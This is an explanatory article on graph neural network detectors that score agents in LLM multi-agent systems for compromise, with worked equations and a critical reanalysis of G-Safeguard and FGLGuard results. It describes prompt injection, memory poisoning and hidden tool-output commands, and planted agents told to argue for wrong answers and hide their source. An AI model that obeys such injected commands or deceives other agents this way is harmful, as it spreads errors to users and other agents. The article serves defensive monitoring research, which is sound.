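# Graph neural networks for detecting malicious agents in multi-agent communication graphs

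## What is a communication graph, and what must a detector find in it?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, each running on a large language model, that work on a shared task by sending one another text. Developers usually give each program, or agent, a role such as planner or checker, and often a memory and access to tools such as web search. In the system's communication graph, each agent is a node, and a directed edge (an arrow) runs from each agent to every agent that receives its messages. The pattern of edges is called the topology, and it can be a chain, a tree, a star around one central agent, or random.

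Errors spread along the same arrows as useful work. An attacker who gains control of one agent can mislead the agents that read its messages, and those can mislead others. Since 2025, several research groups have built detectors that take the whole communication graph as input, including the message texts, and give each agent a risk score, usually between 0 and 1. Most of these detectors use a graph neural network, a model that computes on nodes and edges. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for using the graph: a filter that inspects messages one at a time cannot locate a compromised agent or catch a risk that arises only over several hops. The groups that built the detectors also did much of the published testing.

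### Four agents, three rounds

Suppose that four agents have to answer a quiz question: which planet has the shortest year? The right answer is Mercury. Agent 1 sends its messages to agents 2 and 4, agent 2 sends to agent 3, and agent 3 sends to agent 4, which delivers the final answer. The adjacency matrix A holds the same information as a grid of zeros and ones:

| Sender | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
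|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entry in row i and column j is 1 when agent i's messages reach agent j, which is the convention of Yu and colleagues. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reverse, with a 1 when agent j sends to agent i, so its formulas fit this grid only after the rows and columns are swapped.

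A round is one pass in which the active agents read their incoming messages and reply. An episode is one complete execution of the task, here three rounds long. An attacker controls agent 2 and wants the answer Venus. If a message written in one round reaches its receivers in the next, the episode might run like this:

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mercury | Mercury | Mercury |
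| 2 | Venus | Venus | Venus |
| 3 | Mercury | Venus | Venus |
| 4 | Mercury | Mercury | Venus |

In round 2, agent 3 reads the argument for Venus and switches to that answer. Agent 4 also receives a message from agent 3 in round 2, but it contains agent 3's earlier, correct answer. Agent 4 doesn't receive conflicting messages until round 3, and in this episode it sides with agent 3. The system's final answer is Venus, even though agent 2 never sent agent 4 a message.

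This timing rule comes from *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where a message from round t enters the receiver's update in round t + 1. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different order, in which each agent waits until every agent that sends to it has finished the current round and then reads their new output. Such an order exists only if no path of arrows leads back to its own start. Under this rule, the four agents act in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and the false answer can travel from agent 2 through agent 3 to agent 4 within round 1. The same number of rounds can therefore allow more spread in one paper than in another. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that real systems typically run asynchronously, so the aligned rounds that graph models assume may not exist in practice.

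### How an attack enters and spreads

Wang and colleagues list three ways an attacker can reach an agent. Prompt injection alters the agent's instructions. Memory poisoning plants false records in the agent's stored conversations or in a database it consults. A tool attack comes through an external tool, for example in a web page containing a hidden command. Yan and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) use the same list.

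Attack labels vary between papers. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a test environment for tool-using agents, uses the term direct prompt injection when user input overrides an agent's standing instructions, and indirect prompt injection when the command is in third-party data that the agent retrieves. By these definitions, much of what the graph papers call tool attacks is indirect prompt injection.

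Experimenters usually plant an attacker rather than wait for a real one, so that they know the true label of every node. For the quiz questions, Wang and colleagues instructed the planted agent to argue for a supplied answer and hide where the answer came from. For tool attacks, the agent had to find the instruction hidden in a tool's output and pass it to the other agents. In the memory condition, the agent received a question with corrupted background texts, and its prompt told it to answer from them and convince the others. That prompt didn't ask for deceit, so a detector that has learned to react to evasive wording may find little to detect.

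Agent 2 in the example is a seed attacker, an agent that the attacker compromises directly. Agents 3 and 4 are infected agents, which repeat the harmful answer even though nobody tampered with their prompts, memories or tools. Zhou and colleagues count an agent as infected in round k if it is not a seed attacker, a judge found its output sound in round 0, and the same judge finds that the attack has succeeded on it in round k. They argue that every infected agent has a path back to a seed attacker through other infected agents. This holds only if no agent changes from a right answer to a wrong one on its own, which language models sometimes do.

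Infected agents matter because they keep spreading the error after the seed attacker is gone. Zhou and colleagues deployed attackers in a single round and compared several defences. After three rounds, treating only the attackers left the rate of bad output 11% higher under memory attacks and 30% higher under tool attacks than treating both attackers and infected agents. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the share of undefended agents giving malicious or incorrect answers to commonsense questions rose from 28.75% in round 0 to 54.23% in round 3. Those agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in a random topology.

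By round 3 of the example, agents 2, 3 and 4 all argue for Venus, and their texts may look much alike. Agent 2 differs from the others because it argued for Venus first and had received only messages that said Mercury. A detector needs the arrows and the order of events to identify this difference. It must also work from only the graph and the observed interactions. In the setting of Yan and colleagues, the defender does not know where the attack began, how far it has spread or which way it travelled.

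### From text to a risk score

A neural network computes on numbers, so a separate language model first converts each passage of text into a text embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, of fixed length. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. Yu and colleagues keep their embedding model frozen, so training the detector doesn't change it. The vectors preserve much of the text. Yu and colleagues cite Morris and colleagues (2023), who found that sentence embeddings can be turned back into something close to the original wording. In a detector, the vector that describes an agent is called a node feature, and the vector that describes an arrow is called an edge feature.

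A graph neural network then updates each node's vector with information from the nodes that send to it. This step is message passing, and the "messages" in it are vectors inside the detector, which should not be confused with the agents' texts. One full update of all nodes is a layer. In a common form, the new vector of agent j is

$$h_j^{\text{new}} = \text{combine}\Big(h_j,\ \sum_{i \to j} \alpha_{ij}\, W h_i\Big)$$

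where h stands for a node's current vector, the sum runs over all agents i that send to j, W is a grid of numbers that training adjusts, and α is the weight given to each sender.

As a toy example, let each vector be a single number, 1 for agent 2 after round 1 and 0 for everyone else. Let W be 1, and let "combine" mean adding half of the agent's own number to half of the average over its senders. After one layer, agents 2 and 3 are both at 0.5, and agent 4 is still at 0 because its direct senders all started at 0. After a second layer, agent 2 is at 0.25, agent 3 at 0.5 and agent 4 at 0.125. Information travels one arrow per layer, so a two-layer network gives agent 4 some information about agent 2 but none about agents more than two arrows away.

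Agent 3 now has a higher number than agent 2, the actual source, because plain averaging spreads the evidence between neighbours. A trained network can avoid this because its vectors are long, W is learned, and "combine" can keep an agent's own text separate from what its neighbours contribute. Whether it succeeds depends on the training data.

Attention is a way of choosing the weights α. The network computes a raw score e for each arrow, using the vectors at both ends and sometimes the edge feature, and then rescales the scores so that the weights at each receiver add up to 1:

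$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \to j} \exp(e_{kj})}$$

Agent 4 receives messages from agents 1 and 3. If their raw scores are 0 and 1, their attention weights are 0.27 and 0.73, and agent 4's number after the second layer rises from 0.125 to about 0.18. A high attention weight means that the detector draws heavily on a sender when it updates the receiver, but the weight does not show whether the sender is malicious.

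After the last layer, a small scoring function turns each node's vector into one number, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps that number to a risk score between 0 and 1.

None of the learned parts depends on the number of agents. Every node uses the same W and the same scoring function, and the sum includes however many senders a node has. A network trained on four agents can therefore run on forty without change. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on groups of eight agents and ran it on groups of 20 to 80. The scores may not be accurate on a larger graph, so accuracy has to be tested there.

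There are two main ways to train such a network. In supervised classification, the trainer supplies examples with known labels, say "attacker" or "harmless" for every node, and adjusts the learned numbers until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Wang and colleagues use this method. Unsupervised anomaly detection has the advantage of needing no attack labels or prior examples of the attack. The detector scores an agent by how far it departs from a pattern, such as the behaviour of the rest of the group. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes a detector of this type that combines an agent's own text with information from its direct neighbours and from the whole graph, on the grounds that malicious agents may coordinate or act on others indirectly. The inherent weakness of anomaly detection is that an unusual agent may be harmless, and an error that most of the group has already adopted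 no longer looks unusual.

### Error rates and attack success

Suppose agent 2 is a seed attacker, agents 3 and 4 are infected, and agent 1 is neither. A detector gives agents 1 to 4 the scores 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, and the operator flags every agent above 0.6, so agents 2 and 3 are flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless agents that are flagged. If only seed attackers count as harmful, agents 1, 3 and 4 are harmless, and the rate is 33% because agent 3 is flagged. If infected agents count as harmful too, the rate is zero, but the detector has missed agent 4.

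AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that harmless cases tend to score higher than harmful ones. The same scores can give a different AUROC depending on which agents count as harmful. If only agent 2 does, it outscores two of the three others and the AUROC is 0.67. If agents 2, 3 and 4 all do, each outscores agent 1 and the AUROC is 1.

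A detector's error rate also depends on whether it is counted per agent or per episode. Yu and colleagues score every node where the experimenters planted an attacker, but for other data they use one score per episode, that of the agent that delivers the final answer. Four agents checked in each of three rounds make twelve checks. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 5% per check would give a harmless episode a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. An operator therefore needs a threshold as well as a good AUROC. Yu and colleagues choose theirs to catch as many unsafe episodes as possible while keeping the false-positive rate on harmless episodes under a fixed cap.

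Attack success rate (ASR) measures harm rather than the detector's performance, and papers use the name for quite different quantities. Wang and colleagues define it as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, so ordinary mistakes count. In their results for grade-school mathematics, the ASR of an undefended chain of GPT-4o agents fell from 14.16% in round 0 to 10.83% in round 3. The attack may have faded by itself, but more likely the agents corrected one another's mistakes. Ordinary mistakes probably also account for part of the 28.75% starting rate on commonsense questions. The count seems to exclude the planted attackers, since some runs start at exactly 0%.

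Zhou et al. and Yan et al. report the same agent-level ASR alongside a rate for the whole task. For the quiz questions, Zhou et al. define the whole-task rate as how often the agents' majority vote is correct. A few infected agents raise the ASR but may not change the vote.

Debenedetti and colleagues instead report a targeted ASR, the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was met. Each case in AgentDojo pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to a stranger. Code checks whether the goal was met by inspecting the state of the simulated environment, for instance the mailbox. The paper sometimes also reports an untargeted ASR, the share of cases in which the agent fails to complete the user's task correctly and without side effects. Like the figure in *G-Safeguard*, this includes failures caused by the agent's own incompetence.

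In the example, two of the three agents outside the attacker's control end up wrong, so the ASR is 67% by the agent count. The targeted count treats the episode as a single case, a successful attack. If agent 4 had answered Mars in round 3 through its own error, the ASR would still be 67% by the agent count, but the attack would be a failure by the targeted count.

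## How does a graph attention model turn messages into a risk score for each agent?

The detector FGLGuard (Yu et al., 2026) borrows much of its design from G-Safeguard (Wang et al., ACL 2025). Both embed what the agents write as vectors, pass the vectors along the arrows of the communication graph, and compute a risk score for each agent. Their published equations differ in how they use the text on an arrow to compute that score, which matters most for agents that receive messages from at most one other agent.

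### G-Safeguard, from utterance to risk score

At the end of every round, G-Safeguard builds a new graph from what the agents have written so far. The node feature of agent i in round t is

$$h_i^{(t)} = \mathcal{T}\Big(R_i^{(t)},\ \bigcup_{k=1}^{t-1} R_i^{(k)}\Big)$$

Here R with indices i and t is the text that agent i wrote in round t, the union sign collects its texts from all earlier rounds, and 𝒯 is the embedding model. The node feature therefore covers the agent's whole history in the episode. Wang and colleagues suggest MiniLM, a small language model, for 𝒯, and in their experiments they used Sentence-BERT, which turns whole sentences into vectors.

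The edge feature describes the traffic on one arrow. If agent i has sent agent j a text in K of the rounds so far, the feature is

$$e_{ij}^{(t)} = \mathcal{F}\Big(\big[\mathcal{T}(R_{i\to j}^{(1)}),\ \dots,\ \mathcal{T}(R_{i\to j}^{(K)})\big]\Big)$$

where 𝓕 is a learned function that fuses the K embeddings into one vector of fixed length, whatever their order. K can be smaller than the number of rounds because some systems redraw their connections as they run. In the systems that Wang and colleagues describe, every receiver reads the sender's complete output. The text on the arrow is then the same text that already went into the sender's node feature, and the edge feature adds little unless an agent sends different texts to different receivers.

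The graph neural network then updates each agent's vector, layer by layer:

$$h_i^{(l)} = \text{COMB}\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \text{AGGR}\big\{\psi(h_j^{(l-1)}, e_{ji}) : j \to i\big\}\Big)$$

The calculation runs from the inside out. The function ψ takes the vector of a sender j and the feature of the edge from j to i, and returns a vector, which is called a message in graph networks. AGGR merges all the messages that arrive at agent i into one vector. COMB combines the result with agent i's own vector from the previous layer. Wang and colleagues leave the exact form of AGGR and COMB open. They also print the indices of the edge feature in the opposite order, although their own definition assigns the text that i receives from j to the edge from j to i.

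After the last layer L, a learned function f and the logistic function σ turn each agent's vector into its risk score:

$$p_i = \sigma\big(f_\theta(h_i^{(L)})\big)$$

Training needs a measure of how wrong the scores are. G-Safeguard uses cross-entropy, averaged over agents and rounds:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

The label y is 1 for an attacked agent and 0 for any other. A score of 0.62 gives a loss of 0.48 if the label is 1 and 0.97 if it is 0. A score of 0.99 for an agent labeled 0 gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Training adjusts the learned parts of the network to reduce the average loss. In operation, G-Safeguard removes the outgoing edges of the agents it flags before the next round begins.

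### The attention equations of FGLGuard

FGLGuard describes an agent by the average of its recent text embeddings:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \phi(u_i^t)$$

where u is the text that agent i wrote in round t, φ is a frozen MiniLM model that produces vectors of 384 numbers, and T is the number of recent rounds, which Yu and colleagues set to three. They give a specific reason for using the agent's own history. In their account, G-Safeguard builds node features by aggregating the features of incoming edges, which leaves nothing to describe an agent that has no incoming edges. Sparse topologies often contain such agents.

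Yu and colleagues' account conflicts with the formula for node features in *G-Safeguard*, which also uses the agent's own texts. However, Wang and colleagues state in describing their experiments that the text embeddings serve as the graph's edges, which fits Yu and colleagues' account better. The software behind the published results may therefore differ from the published formula.

From these features, FGLGuard computes attention weights, new vectors and finally scores. Yu and colleagues use the letter e for both the edge feature and the raw attention score. Here z stands for the raw score, also called the attention logit, and g for the activation function that they write as σ. They also join three vectors end to end and multiply them by one long learned vector a. The first equation below gives the same result as a sum of three products, each with its own part of a:

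$$z_{ij}^{(\ell)} = \text{LeakyReLU}\Big(a_{\ell,1}^\top W_\ell h_i^{(\ell)} + a_{\ell,2}^\top W_\ell h_j^{(\ell)} + a_{\ell,3}^\top U_\ell\,\psi(e_{ij})\Big)$$

$$\alpha_{ij}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij}^{(\ell)})}{\sum_{i':A_{i'j}=1}\exp(z_{i'j}^{(\ell)})}$$

$$h_j^{(\ell+1)} = g\Big(\sum_{i:A_{ij}=1}\alpha_{ij}^{(\ell)}\,W_\ell h_i^{(\ell)}\Big)$$

$$s_j = \sigma\big(w^\top h_j^{(L)} + b\big)$$

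| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, j | the sender and the receiver |
| i′ | a counter that runs over all agents that send to j |
| ℓ, L | the current layer and the number of layers, which is 2 |
| h | an agent's current vector, equal to x before the first layer |
| A | the adjacency matrix, with a 1 where i sends to j |
| e, ψ(e) | the edge feature, a sequence of embeddings with one per round, and its average over the rounds |
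| W, U | learned matrices that transform node vectors and edge vectors |
| a | a learned vector in three parts, for the sender (1), the receiver (2) and the edge (3) |
| LeakyReLU | a function that keeps positive numbers as they are and shrinks negative ones towards zero |
| α | the attention weight of sender i at receiver j |
| g | a nonlinear function of each number in the vector |
| w, b | a learned vector and a learned number that produce the final value |
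| σ | the logistic function |
| s | the risk score of agent j |

Yu and colleagues use four attention heads, which are copies of the attention calculation with separate learned weights, and hidden vectors of 256 numbers. The detector has about half a million parameters, and one check takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The training loss is again cross-entropy, plus a term that keeps the models that different organisations train close to a shared model.

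### Two senders and one sender

The edge feature appears only in the first of the four equations, where it helps set the raw score. The third equation averages only node vectors. In G-Safeguard's printed update, by contrast, the edge feature is an input to the message.

The quiz example shows what this changes. Agent 4 receives messages from agent 1, which argues for Mercury, and from agent 3, which has switched to Venus. Let the transformed vectors be single numbers, 0 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 3, and let the attention logits be 0 and ln 3, which is about 1.10. The exponentials are 1 and 3, so the weights are 1/4 and 3/4:

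$$0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$$

If w = 2, b = −1 and g returns its input unchanged, the final value is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, which the logistic function converts to a risk score of 0.62. If different edge features swapped the two logits, the weighted average would be 0.25 and the risk score 0.38. An edge feature can therefore change the score by shifting weight from one sender to another.

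Agent 3 receives messages only from agent 2. Its single attention weight is

$$\alpha_{23} = \frac{\exp(z_{23})}{\exp(z_{23})} = 1$$

for every possible value of the logit. Random numbers in place of the edge feature would leave agent 3's new vector unchanged. G-Safeguard's printed update has no such gap. If ψ simply added the edge feature to the sender's vector, a sender at 1 would deliver 1.5 over an edge with the feature 0.5, and 0.5 over an edge with the feature −0.5, even if it were the only sender.

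In a chain, no agent has more than one sender, so the edge features have no effect under FGLGuard's equations as printed. Yu and colleagues converted two of their test collections, R-Judge and AgentDojo, into chains.

Chen and Chen (2021), in *Edge-Featured Graph Attention Network*, described a related weakness of earlier networks. They wanted to find bank customers with suspicious behaviour in trading networks, where the amounts of money on the edges may reveal more than the data on the customers. Suppose all nodes have the same features and only the edges differ. If the edges are used only as weights that add up to 1, each node takes a weighted average of identical vectors and gets the same vector back. The network then cannot learn anything from the edges, however many senders a node has.

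Chen and Chen let the edge feature influence only the attention weights within each layer, because they feared that mixing edge content into the node vectors at every step would make the network confusing. Each layer also computes a second vector, which joins every sender's vector to the edge feature. These second vectors skip the remaining layers and go straight to a final merge layer, which produces the prediction, so the edge content still reaches the output.

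G-Safeguard cites this design as the model for ψ, but the design fits the paper's formula only loosely, because in the formula edge content enters the node vectors at every layer. Chen and Chen also worked with undirected graphs, and removed the directions from their trading networks to suit the method. A detector that has to trace who influenced whom needs those directions, but Wang and colleagues do not describe how they adapted the method.

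### Which sender gets the most weight

The swap of logits in the example required edge features that differ between agent 4's two incoming arrows. FGLGuard's definitions rule this out. Yu and colleagues define the edge feature as the sequence of the receiving agent's embeddings, and ψ averages that sequence over the rounds. The result is

$$\psi(e_{ij}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \phi(u_j^t) = x_j$$

which is the receiver's own node feature, and it is the same on every arrow that leads to j. In G-Safeguard's formula, the edge feature comes from the text that the sender transmitted, so it can vary from one arrow to the next.

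A trained layer of standard graph attention ranks all nodes in the graph once, and every receiver uses that ranking for its own senders. *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) proves this and calls it static attention. The proof splits the learned vector a into one part for the sender and one for the receiver, so the raw score is the LeakyReLU of a sender term plus a receiver term. All senders to the same agent share the same receiver term, so it doesn't affect their order, and neither LeakyReLU nor the exponential changes the order either. FGLGuard adds an edge term, but as printed that term also depends only on the receiver, so the argument still applies.

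The receiver's text can still change how evenly the weights are divided. Suppose two senders have sums of 0 and 1.10 before the LeakyReLU, and the receiver's terms lower both by 5, to −5 and −3.90. A LeakyReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 turns these into −1 and −0.78. The weights then change from 0.25 and 0.75 to about 0.45 and 0.55, so the second sender still has the larger weight. Raising both sums by 5 would leave the weights at 0.25 and 0.75.

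This restriction limits how a detector can handle disagreement. It might be useful to give more weight to a sender that contradicts the receiver. An agent that argues for Mercury would then give more weight to a sender that argues for Venus, and vice versa. A single static attention head cannot do both. Four heads can hold four different rankings, but each ranking is still the same for all receivers.

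Brody and colleagues built a small test of the restriction. Each node in one row has a letter, and the network must find the number stored at the node with the same letter in another row. A standard attention network with one head could not fit even the training examples. With eight heads it fitted them but did poorly on new ones. A variant called GATv2 scored 100% on both with a single head. It applies the LeakyReLU before the multiplication by a (the square brackets join the two vectors end to end):

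$$z_{ij} = a^\top\,\text{LeakyReLU}\big(W[h_i;\ h_j]\big)$$

FGLGuard keeps the order of operations used before GATv2. GATv2 also did better on the 12 other benchmarks Brody and colleagues tried, but these involved data such as molecules and program code, and the result may differ for agents' messages. If harmful text is recognisable on its own, a detector may need only one ranking of senders from most to least suspicious.

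### Agents with few or no senders

A self-loop is an arrow from a node to itself. In an attention network, it adds the node's own vector to the weighted average. G-Safeguard doesn't need self-loops, because COMB receives the agent's own vector separately. FGLGuard's third equation has no separate input for that vector, and its sum includes only agents that send to j. The table shows which agents' texts can affect each score in the quiz example after two layers, first with the equations as printed and then with self-loops added.

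| Agent | Receives from | Equations as printed | With self-loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | nobody's text | its own text |
| 2 | agent 1 | nobody's text | texts of 1 and 2 |
| 3 | agent 2 | text of 1 | texts of 1, 2 and 3 |
| 4 | agents 1 and 3 | text of 2; texts of 1, 3 and 4 only through the weights | texts of all four |

As printed, the equations would give agent 2, the seed attacker, the same score regardless of what any agent wrote. Its first-layer vector contains agent 1's text, but its second-layer vector is computed from agent 1's first-layer vector, which is an empty sum. Agent 3's score would depend on agent 1's text but not on anything agents 2 or 3 wrote. An isolated agent's score would be constant.

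The software probably adds self-loops. Yu and colleagues chose node features from each agent's own history so that isolated agents could be judged, and without self-loops those features could not affect an isolated agent's score. They also list PyTorch Geometric among their software, and its standard attention layer adds self-loops unless the programmer switches them off. However, neither the equations nor the settings listed in the supplement mention self-loops, and the test results don't settle the question. Detection was weakest in teams of three, with an AUROC of 0.55, and Yu and colleagues point out that the final agent in such teams is often isolated. Detection could be weak there without self-loops, because the detector could not tell isolated agents apart, or with them, because it would still have only one agent's text to go on.

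With self-loops, agent 3 would weigh two vectors, its own and agent 2's, and an isolated agent would give its own vector the full weight of 1. A self-loop also needs an edge feature, for which Chen and Chen use the average over all edges that touch the node. If FGLGuard averaged the incoming edges, this would again give the receiver's own feature, so the edge term would still not favour one vector over another.

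### Attack success with and without G-Safeguard

To create training data, Wang and colleagues generated communication graphs with edge densities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, where 1.0 means every agent is connected to every other. They combined these graphs with questions from CSQA (commonsense), MMLU (school and university subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), drew 800 samples at random from the combinations, and made some of the agents attackers. The tool attacks came from InjecAgent, a collection of commands hidden in tool outputs, and the memory attacks followed the set-up of PoisonRAG, which inserts false records. They trained the detector only on traffic from agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

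Wang and colleagues then tested G-Safeguard on agents that ran on five models, in chains, trees, stars and random graphs. The models were current in 2024 and early 2025, so the results do not show how the detector would perform on newer models' traffic. The table gives the agent-level ASR after round 3, in percent, first without G-Safeguard and then with it. Each entry is an average over the four topologies, calculated from results in the paper's appendix.

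| Model | Prompt injection, CSQA | Prompt injection, MMLU | Prompt injection, GSM8K | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 → 29 | 33 → 20 | 17 → 10 | 38 → 3 | 16 → 10 |
| GPT-4o | 38 → 24 | 24 → 11 | 8 → 7 | 10 → 3 | 19 → 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54 → 36 | 44 → 18 | 10 → 5 | 69 → 55 | 45 → 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48 → 29 | 44 → 21 | 8 → 6 | 20 → 27 | 44 → 33 |
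| DeepSeek-V3 | 67 → 30 | 42 → 8 | 9 → 8 | 52 → 38 | 36 → 14 |

On CSQA, MMLU and the memory attacks, the ASR was lower with the guard in all 60 combinations of model, topology and test. The largest gap was for DeepSeek-V3 in a star topology on CSQA, where the ASR was 74.37% without the guard and 29.06% with it. In many cases the guard kept the ASR near its starting level. For GPT-4o-mini in a random topology on CSQA, the ASR nearly doubled without the guard but went from 29.78% to 29.37% with it. The guard thus prevented most of the spread but did not reduce the initial errors. The system's final answer also suffered without the guard. On CSQA, the majority vote of DeepSeek-V3 or Llama agents in densely connected topologies was right less than half the time.

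The mathematics results provide little evidence about the detector. The attackers were told to contradict the other agents, even when those agents were right, but this had little effect on most models. Without a defence, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku in a chain went from 6.67% to only 7.08%.

Tool attacks produced the clearest failures. The guard raised the ASR of Claude 3.5 Haiku in all four topologies:

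| Topology | Round 0, without and with guard | Round 3, without guard | Round 3, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5.83 and 5.83 | 20.83 | 29.16 |
| Tree | 4.31 and 6.89 | 25.86 | 29.31 |
| Star | 6.67 and 5.00 | 16.67 | 25.00 |
| Random | 5.00 and 5.83 | 17.50 | 24.16 |

The rate was also higher with the guard for DeepSeek-V3 in chains and trees and, by less than one point, for GPT-4o in random graphs. In total, it was higher with the guard in 7 of the 20 tool-attack comparisons. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the guard protects effectively in all the scenarios they tested, and they report an average reduction of 12.67 percentage points for tool attacks. Much of that average comes from GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the training traffic and had a reduction of about 34 points.

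The choice of test cases also favoured GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues selected InjecAgent cases that had failed against this model, so its agents started with an ASR of only about 3%. Nearly all of the later harm had to come through messages from other agents, and a guard that cuts connections is well suited to stopping that. Llama agents started at between 37% and 50%, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that cutting connections cannot undo the harm to an agent that the attack has already misled.

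This does not explain the results for Claude, whose agents also started at a low rate. In the undefended chain, their ASR stayed at 20.83% from round 1 to round 3, while in the guarded chain it rose from 23.33% to 29.16%. Perhaps the detector flagged harmless agents and so cut off messages that would have kept others from following the hidden command. The paper does not test this idea. It reports how accurately the detector recognised attackers under memory attacks and among role-playing agents, but not under tool attacks.

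The differences for Claude are small in absolute terms. The percentages for the chain, star and random graphs are consistent with counts out of 120 agent outputs, which would mean 35 bad outputs in the guarded chain and 25 in the undefended one. Chance could explain a gap this size in one topology, particularly since agents in the same episode influence one another, but it is less likely to explain increases in all four.

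Chance also affects the favourable results. The guard can first intervene after round 0, so the guarded and undefended runs should start at about the same rate. For Llama in a star under tool attack, the guarded runs started at 38.79% and the undefended runs at 49.14%. The gap after round 3 was 21.55 points, so nearly half of it existed before the guard could intervene.

The published tables also contain some errors. For DeepSeek-V3 in a chain under tool attack, the main table gives 42.67% both with and without the guard, while the appendix gives 50.88% with it. On MMLU, the undefended chains of Llama and DeepSeek-V3 start three points apart, but have the same ASR in rounds 1 and 2 and differ by only 0.01 points in round 3. One of these rows is probably a copy of the other. If the DeepSeek row is the copy, its drop from 43.68% to 10.45% in that chain is not a real measurement. In the other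 three topologies, DeepSeek-V3's ASR on the same questions still falls from 31–46% without the guard to 5–8% with it.

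## How do the models represent time, and does it help?

G-Safeguard and FGLGuard reduce what an agent wrote over several rounds to a single vector before the graph network runs. In the quiz example, that can hide who argued for Venus first. Two other designs keep more of the order of events. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) builds a new graph for every round and treats the graphs as a sequence. PropGuard, by Yan and colleagues, gives each agent a separate node in every round.

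### What one vector per agent loses

The table shows what FGLGuard's three-round average loses. It simplifies each embedding to a single number, 1 for a text supporting Venus and 0 for one supporting Mercury. It also adds a fifth agent to the quiz, an attacker that argues for Venus once and then returns to Mercury. The last column assumes that every agent repeats its round 3 answer through round 6.

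| Agent | Rounds 1, 2, 3 | Average after round 3 | Average after round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (seed attacker) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 (attacks once) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

One harmful text in three gives an average of 0.33, whatever its position. After round 3, agent 5, which attacked in round 1, therefore has the same average as agent 4, which gave in only in round 3. A harmful text leaves the window after three rounds. Agent 5 then looks like the harmless agent 1, while its possible victims are at 1. The average after round 3 partly reflects the order, since agents that switched earlier have higher values, but by round 6 agents 2, 3 and 4 are identical. FGLGuard's real embeddings retain far more detail, but their average does not depend on their order either.

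Yu and colleagues ran their agents for at most four rounds, so the three-round window left out at most one. Their ablations, which remove or change one part of a system at a time, cover the training objective, team size, topology, the agents' language model and the intervention. None of them changes the window's length, so they don't show whether a longer or shorter memory would work better.

G-Safeguard has no window, but the function that combines its edge features ignores their order. Wang and colleagues recover some of this lost information outside the neural network by running the detector again after each round. After round 1, only agent 2 has argued for Venus, so a good detector can flag it before agent 3 changes its answer. An operator who first runs the detector after round 3 doesn't have this advantage.

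In INFA-GUARD, Zhou, Lu and colleagues condense the embeddings from all rounds so far into three vectors instead of one. They also train parallel branches of the graph network for different stages of the conversation, so the weights can differ between early and late rounds.

### GUARDIAN: learning to rebuild each round

GUARDIAN is an unsupervised anomaly detector. In its graphs, an edge runs from agent i in one round to agent j in the next if agent j read agent i's response. BERT, an older language model, turns each agent's response into a node feature. GUARDIAN compresses the graphs, rebuilds the current one, and flags the agents it rebuilds badly as suspicious.

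A graph convolutional network (GCN) first processes each round separately:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \text{ReLU}\big(D^{-1/2} A\, D^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big)$$

Here H holds the agents' vectors in layer l, starting with the BERT embeddings. A is the round's adjacency matrix, D holds each agent's number of connections, W is a learned matrix, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A GCN calculates each neighbour's weight from the numbers of connections, whereas an attention network learns it. Two layers turn the graph of round t into a set of agent vectors, Z_t.

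A Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then combines the results of all rounds up to the current round T:

$$\text{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)V$$

Q, K and V are three learned transformations of the sequence of Z vectors, and d is the length of the vectors in K. The product of Q and K measures how relevant each round is to every other round, and softmax turns the results into weights, as in graph attention. The output for round T is therefore a mixture that can include information from earlier rounds.

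Two decoders work from this output. One rebuilds the text embeddings of round T, and the other rebuilds its connections. The training loss combines their errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{stru}$$

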